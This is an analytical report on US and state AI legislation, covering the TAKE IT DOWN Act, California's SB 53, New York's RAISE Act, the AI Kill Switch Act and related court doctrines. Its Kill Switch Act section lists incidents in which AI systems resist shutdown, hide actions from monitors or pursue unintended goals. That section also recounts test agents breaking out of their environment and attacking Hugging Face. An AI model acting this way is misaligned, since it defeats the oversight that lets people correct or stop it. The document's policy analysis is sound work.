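The Pentagon could also end the dispute itself. Section 4713 requires agency heads to review their determinations every year, and a new secretary could lift this one without a court's permission. There was little sign of that in September, when the commerce secretary said Anthropic had settled its differences with the government and the Pentagon replied that the company was still a supply-chain risk. Even a complete victory in court would only make Anthropic eligible for defence contracts again, since the Pentagon could still buy AI from other companies.

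## New AI statutes compared with existing agency powers

The Pentagon cases largely concerned whether older procurement laws cover a supplier who insists on contract terms. Such disputes are less likely when a legislature has passed an AI law that specifies what an agency may do. Congress has passed such a law for intimate images on online platforms, and California, New York and Illinois have passed them for companies that build the most powerful models.

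### The Take It Down Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, its two main changes are new crimes for publishing such images and new duties for platforms, which the FTC enforces. The act covers AI fakes by defining a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made with AI or other software, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one.

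Someone who finds such an image sends the platform a signed request that identifies it and states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about.

The FTC's power to punish a platform comes from one sentence in the statute, which, like the children's privacy law, treats a failure to comply as "a violation of a rule" on unfair or deceptive practices. The commission can therefore seek fines and refunds without first spending years making a rule. Mondaq's *Trump signs law expanding tech platform requirements and FTC enforcement* adds that the commission can also fine nonprofit platforms, although most nonprofits are outside its usual authority.

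The maximum fine is $53,088 per violation, so a platform that ignored 100 valid requests could owe about $5.3 million. The FTC Act also counts each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation. If the 100 images stayed up ten days too long, the theoretical maximum would be about $53 million.

A platform could hardly argue that Congress never meant the FTC to regulate AI fakes, or that the statute allows only an injunction. Only Congress can repeal the 48-hour duty, so the commissioners cannot cancel it as they did Rytr's order.

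### Enforcement since May 2026

Platforms had a year to prepare. When it ended, the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) announced a complaint website and told platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance. That month, the FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The letters said the companies appeared to lack a process for removal requests, but added that this was not a formal determination.

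The act fits social media better than it fits these companies. Its removal duty applies to images published on a platform, so it may not cover a tool that sends a fake only to the customer who ordered it. A nudify site could also add a removal request form, honour every request and keep making the images, because the platform duties do not ban the tool. The order against Rytr did ban a tool, but on a much weaker legal basis.

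In September the FTC was still inviting complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it does not appear to have sued or fined anyone under the TAKE IT DOWN Act by early December. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, which campaigned for the law, reports the first seizures of website domains under it. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of lawsuits is still weak evidence of how strictly the FTC will enforce the act.

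### State laws on the most powerful models

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
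- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes the risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played;
- regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), a violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. That is at most 0.2 percent of revenue for any company that can be fined. The duty to follow a published framework works much like deception law, since it holds a company to its own promises. California improves on Section 5 by requiring the company to make those promises.

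New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports the same $500 million threshold, a 72-hour deadline to report incidents, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state attorney general can sue for the fines, and an office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits give the state a check on what companies report about themselves, which published frameworks alone do not provide.

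*Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine limit federal agencies, so neither threatens these state laws directly. The main legal risks to the state laws are First Amendment challenges and federal law that overrides them.

### How few laws allow anyone to stop a model

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies, and found binding requirements to stop an AI system or service in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. The California act is about labelling. If a licensee alters a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, but can keep running the system for everyone else.

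The ratio of seven to forty slightly overstates the gap, because thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots and nearly a dozen are voluntary standards, pledges or company policies, which would not contain a binding duty. Perez's finding about SB 53 and the RAISE Act matters more. Both laws require a developer to report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but neither lets an official order the developer to stop running that model.

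The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine a provider that refuses, and the maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Vietnamese agencies can require a company to suspend a system after a serious incident. But shutting off a model does not reverse the emails and payments an AI agent has already sent, and Perez found no law that specifies in what order to shut down an agent's parts, what records to preserve, or when the agent may resume.

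### Federal proposals

Congress has not enacted a comparable law for frontier models. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that recommends four layers of controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding". Perez notes that the accord contains no stopping provision.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026) describes a bargain in which the largest developers would face binding federal audits and states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years, though they could still regulate how people use AI. In July Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI development and deployment.

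Dario Amodei went further in November, proposing a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

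The objection has some merit. Anthropic already publishes risk assessments and works with outside testers, so the plan would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does neither. A new agency would also need technical advice, and the leading labs employ most of the people who could give it. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt start-ups, but it wouldn't help a large challenger if the government blocked its training run just as the company was catching up. But Sacks defended the June export order, under which officials controlled a release without any published criteria. A well-connected company can influence unpublished criteria at least as easily as a statute.

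### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most precise federal proposal so far is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. It would apply to companies that sell access to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The secretary of homeland security would require these companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from answering and shut it down.

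The secretary could order such steps after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

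The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must obey it as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and tell users how the order affects them. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The secretary must report to Congress on every order. Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June.

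However, the secretary probably could not have used this bill against Fable 5. Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards, but nobody reported that the model had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused large losses. Even if the government was right about the danger, it would have had to wait for an incident before using the bill.

The bill also excludes events during "structured testing", which might apply to an incident that Perez recounts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could argue that this happened during a test, but the government would reply that the test ended when the agents reached the internet. The bill covers only technology that a company offers to others, so it might not cover a model still in development.

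Read literally, the bill's "loss of control" category is too broad, since it covers a coding agent that deletes a file its user wanted to keep. A company would argue that the phrase describes something far more serious. Because the bill sets no minimum harm for this category, a court would have to decide how serious an incident must be.

The fines are also open to legal challenge. After a hearing inside the department, the secretary could fine a company that disobeyed an order up to $20 million a day. The company would cite *Jarkesy* to demand a jury. The government could rely on *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers for breaking workplace safety duties that Congress had created. Congress could avoid the dispute by making the government sue to collect the fine, as the FCC must.

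### What a specific clause changes in court

Suppose Congress passed a much simpler law: "The Secretary may take any action on artificial intelligence that the Secretary considers to be in the public interest." The secretary then orders a company to withdraw its leading model.

*Loper Bright* would not necessarily defeat the order, because the clause expressly gives the secretary discretion. The Supreme Court upheld a "public interest" standard for broadcast licences in 1943. A judge would still have to decide the limits of that discretion, and withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users would probably raise a major question. Barrett might accept that a law about AI covers the order. Gorsuch would look for specific words about taking models off the market, and the law has none. The company would also argue that Congress gave the secretary no standard to apply, so neither the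 company nor the court could tell what the company had done wrong.

A longer clause removes most of these arguments.

| Part of the clause | Sample wording | The argument it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | "A 'frontier model' is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations." | Congress was not thinking of this technology |
| Trigger | "If the Secretary finds that a frontier model has interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down," | The agency can act for any reason it likes |
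| Remedy | "the Secretary may order the developer to suspend access to the model for up to 30 days." | The statute allows some response, but not this one |
| Review | "The developer may petition the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days." | The company has no fair way to contest the order |

Under this clause, the dispute would mostly be about facts. The developer could say that its model never received the instruction, or that a network fault stopped it from responding. The secretary would need evidence, but would not have to persuade a judge that "export" covers answering a prompt. The order would still have vast economic effects, but the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization, which the clause provides.

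The FTC lost *AMG* because the provision it relied on did not authorize the remedy, and the FDA lost its laboratory-test rule because its statute did not cover the product. But *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reads the major questions doctrine as requiring a statute to make clear that a policy is within the agency's authority, without listing every policy. A law that named the product and the remedy could therefore leave the agency some discretion over the trigger, within limits set by the law.

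### Making a clear power fast enough

Mark and Scher, who work at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that no agency can use existing law to require government approval before a developer releases a dangerous model, or to impose secrecy rules on some AI research. In their view, the Defense Production Act helps the government secure supplies for defence but does not let it keep products from the public. They wrote before the June 2026 export order, which restricted access to a model. No court reviewed that order, so it is only weak evidence against their conclusion.

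Mark and Scher think a clear statute would still fail if the agency had to follow ordinary procedures. For a significant rule, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review the draft. Public comment takes another 30 to 60 days, and the budget office can then take up to 90 more to review the final version. These steps can total 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer comments. If the rule makes companies fill in standard forms, a separate paperwork law adds steps that Mark and Scher put at up to 208 days, though the steps they list total 268 because they include a further 60 days for the budget office's decision.

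Congress can shorten the rulemaking process, and Mark and Scher want it to exempt an AI agency from all three requirements. Without an exemption, the agency would have to rely on the exceptions for military and foreign affairs or for "good cause". Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, though they accepted it when the government changed its rules on revoking pilots' licences for security reasons after the September 11 attacks.

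The AI Kill Switch Act would give the secretary 90 days to issue the main rules but would not waive public comment or the paperwork law. The secretary would have to miss the deadline or skip a required step and risk losing in court, as the FTC did with its subscription rule. The bill's emergency orders avoid the problem because an order against one company does not need public comment. A sensible law would put definitions and testing standards in rules, which benefit from comment, and use orders for emergencies. Exempting the rules from both requirements would be faster, but the agency would lose its best chance to learn that a technical standard is wrong before it binds anyone.

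### The case for existing agencies

Existing agencies can act before Congress passes a new AI statute. The FCC ruled on AI voices about three months after it asked for comments, and the Commerce Department took two models off the market in an evening. A remedy that courts later reject can still prevent some harm before they rule.

Existing agencies also have staff who know the subject. The FDA, for example, can use what it learned from reviewing older AI tools for reading scans to judge new ones. A new AI agency would have to hire from the companies it regulates, which makes Sacks's worry about capture more serious.

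Broad statutory terms can stay useful as technology changes. The FTC can apply the 1938 ban on "deceptive" practices to a false claim about a chatbot without an amendment. A list of the deceptive practices known in 1938 would be of little use now. The word "artificial" in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 has lasted for the same reason. Broad terms work best when an agency uses them against the kind of harm Congress meant to stop.

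Congress is slow to pass new laws. The House has voted twice to let the Commerce Department control remote access to AI technology and once to restore the FTC's power to obtain refunds, but none of those bills has become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. The Take It Down Act did become law, after the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. But almost nobody defends publishing fake nude images, and the First Lady championed the bill, whereas a law on frontier models would have organized opponents.

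The case for relying on existing agency powers is strongest for ordinary frauds and for products that an agency already regulates. It is much weaker for frontier models, because the existing statutes that could be used to stop a model deal with exports and procurement. Officials who want to use them to address a safety problem have to describe it as an export or procurement problem, and a court may not accept that description.

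### Free speech challenges to AI statutes

Congress can answer arguments about an agency's authority with a specific clause, but the statute must still comply with the Constitution. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect AI algorithms and text that people produce with a language model, but probably not model weights. They think courts would probably allow a licensing system for releasing models if it had clear procedures, and would be much more suspicious of a ban on publishing research. If a law targets the content of a model's output, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, the government would have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They think the government would get some support from *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let it forbid legal training for terrorist groups without proof of an imminent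 attack.

The first tests concern state laws. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, criticizes both Musk and such apps but thinks the ban is far too broad. The federal act is easier to defend because it criminalizes publishing a realistic image of an identifiable person without consent, not the software. Its removal duty is more open to challenge. Platforms risk a fine for keeping an unlawful image but face no liability under the act for deleting a lawful one in good faith, so cautious platforms will delete lawful images too. The act also gives the person who posted the image no way to object.

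SB 53's compulsory disclosures could face a different challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly makes it publish its views on catastrophic risk. California would answer that SB 53 requires factual information about safety practices, which is closer to what governments routinely require from makers of dangerous products.

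### Federal displacement and limits on delegation

Congress can also override a state law. The president's December 2025 order cannot do this alone, but the Obernolte–Trahan draft would probably suspend large parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, since all three regulate developers. Whether the public gained would depend on the federal audits that replaced them. If those audits were weak or late, the country could have less oversight for three years than it has now.

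California's emergency services office can recognize federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply with California law by following the federal rules. This reduces duplicate paperwork and weakens the argument that fifty state laws make compliance impossible.

Congress also cannot delegate its lawmaking power to an agency. It must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has used this test since 1928 and has seldom found that a law fails it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service because Congress had set limits on it. Three justices dissented, so a statute that let an agency regulate AI with only the "public interest" as a guide would attract a challenge. The AI Kill Switch Act would almost certainly pass the test, because it defines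 the incidents that allow an order and requires a proportionate response.

### Definitions that age

SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act measure models differently, so their coverage will change in opposite directions as computing gets cheaper. California's SB 53 counts computing operations. As chips improve, more developers will be able to afford 10^26 operations, so the law will cover more models, including some no longer near the frontier. The federal bill uses the cost of the computing power at current cloud prices. If prices halved, a $120 million training run would cost $60 million, and an equally capable new model would fall outside the bill's definition. A developer that found a more efficient training method could avoid meeting either definition.

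California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's law every year, beginning by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Under the federal bill, the secretary would update the definitions by rule every year. This would be faster, but a secretary who disliked the law could narrow the definitions to exclude most companies. A court could check whether the secretary had considered the factors listed in the bill, such as the burden on small businesses and the need to cover dangerous capabilities.

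### When nobody enforces the law

A statute is harder to withdraw than an order, but officials can still choose not to enforce it. Only the FTC can enforce the Take It Down Act's duties on platforms, and only the attorney general can collect SB 53's fines. The Take It Down Act says that the commission "shall enforce" its provisions, but courts rarely read such words as requiring an agency to bring a particular case, and the commission could rely on *Heckler v. Chaney* to defend a decision to bring none. The president can also now dismiss commissioners who want to enforce a law against the White House's wishes.

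Legislatures can reduce this risk by giving more people the power to sue. Congress did so for automated calls, but not for the platform duties in the Take It Down Act. If a platform leaves a fake nude photo of a woman online after 48 hours, she can report the platform to the FTC but cannot sue it under the act.
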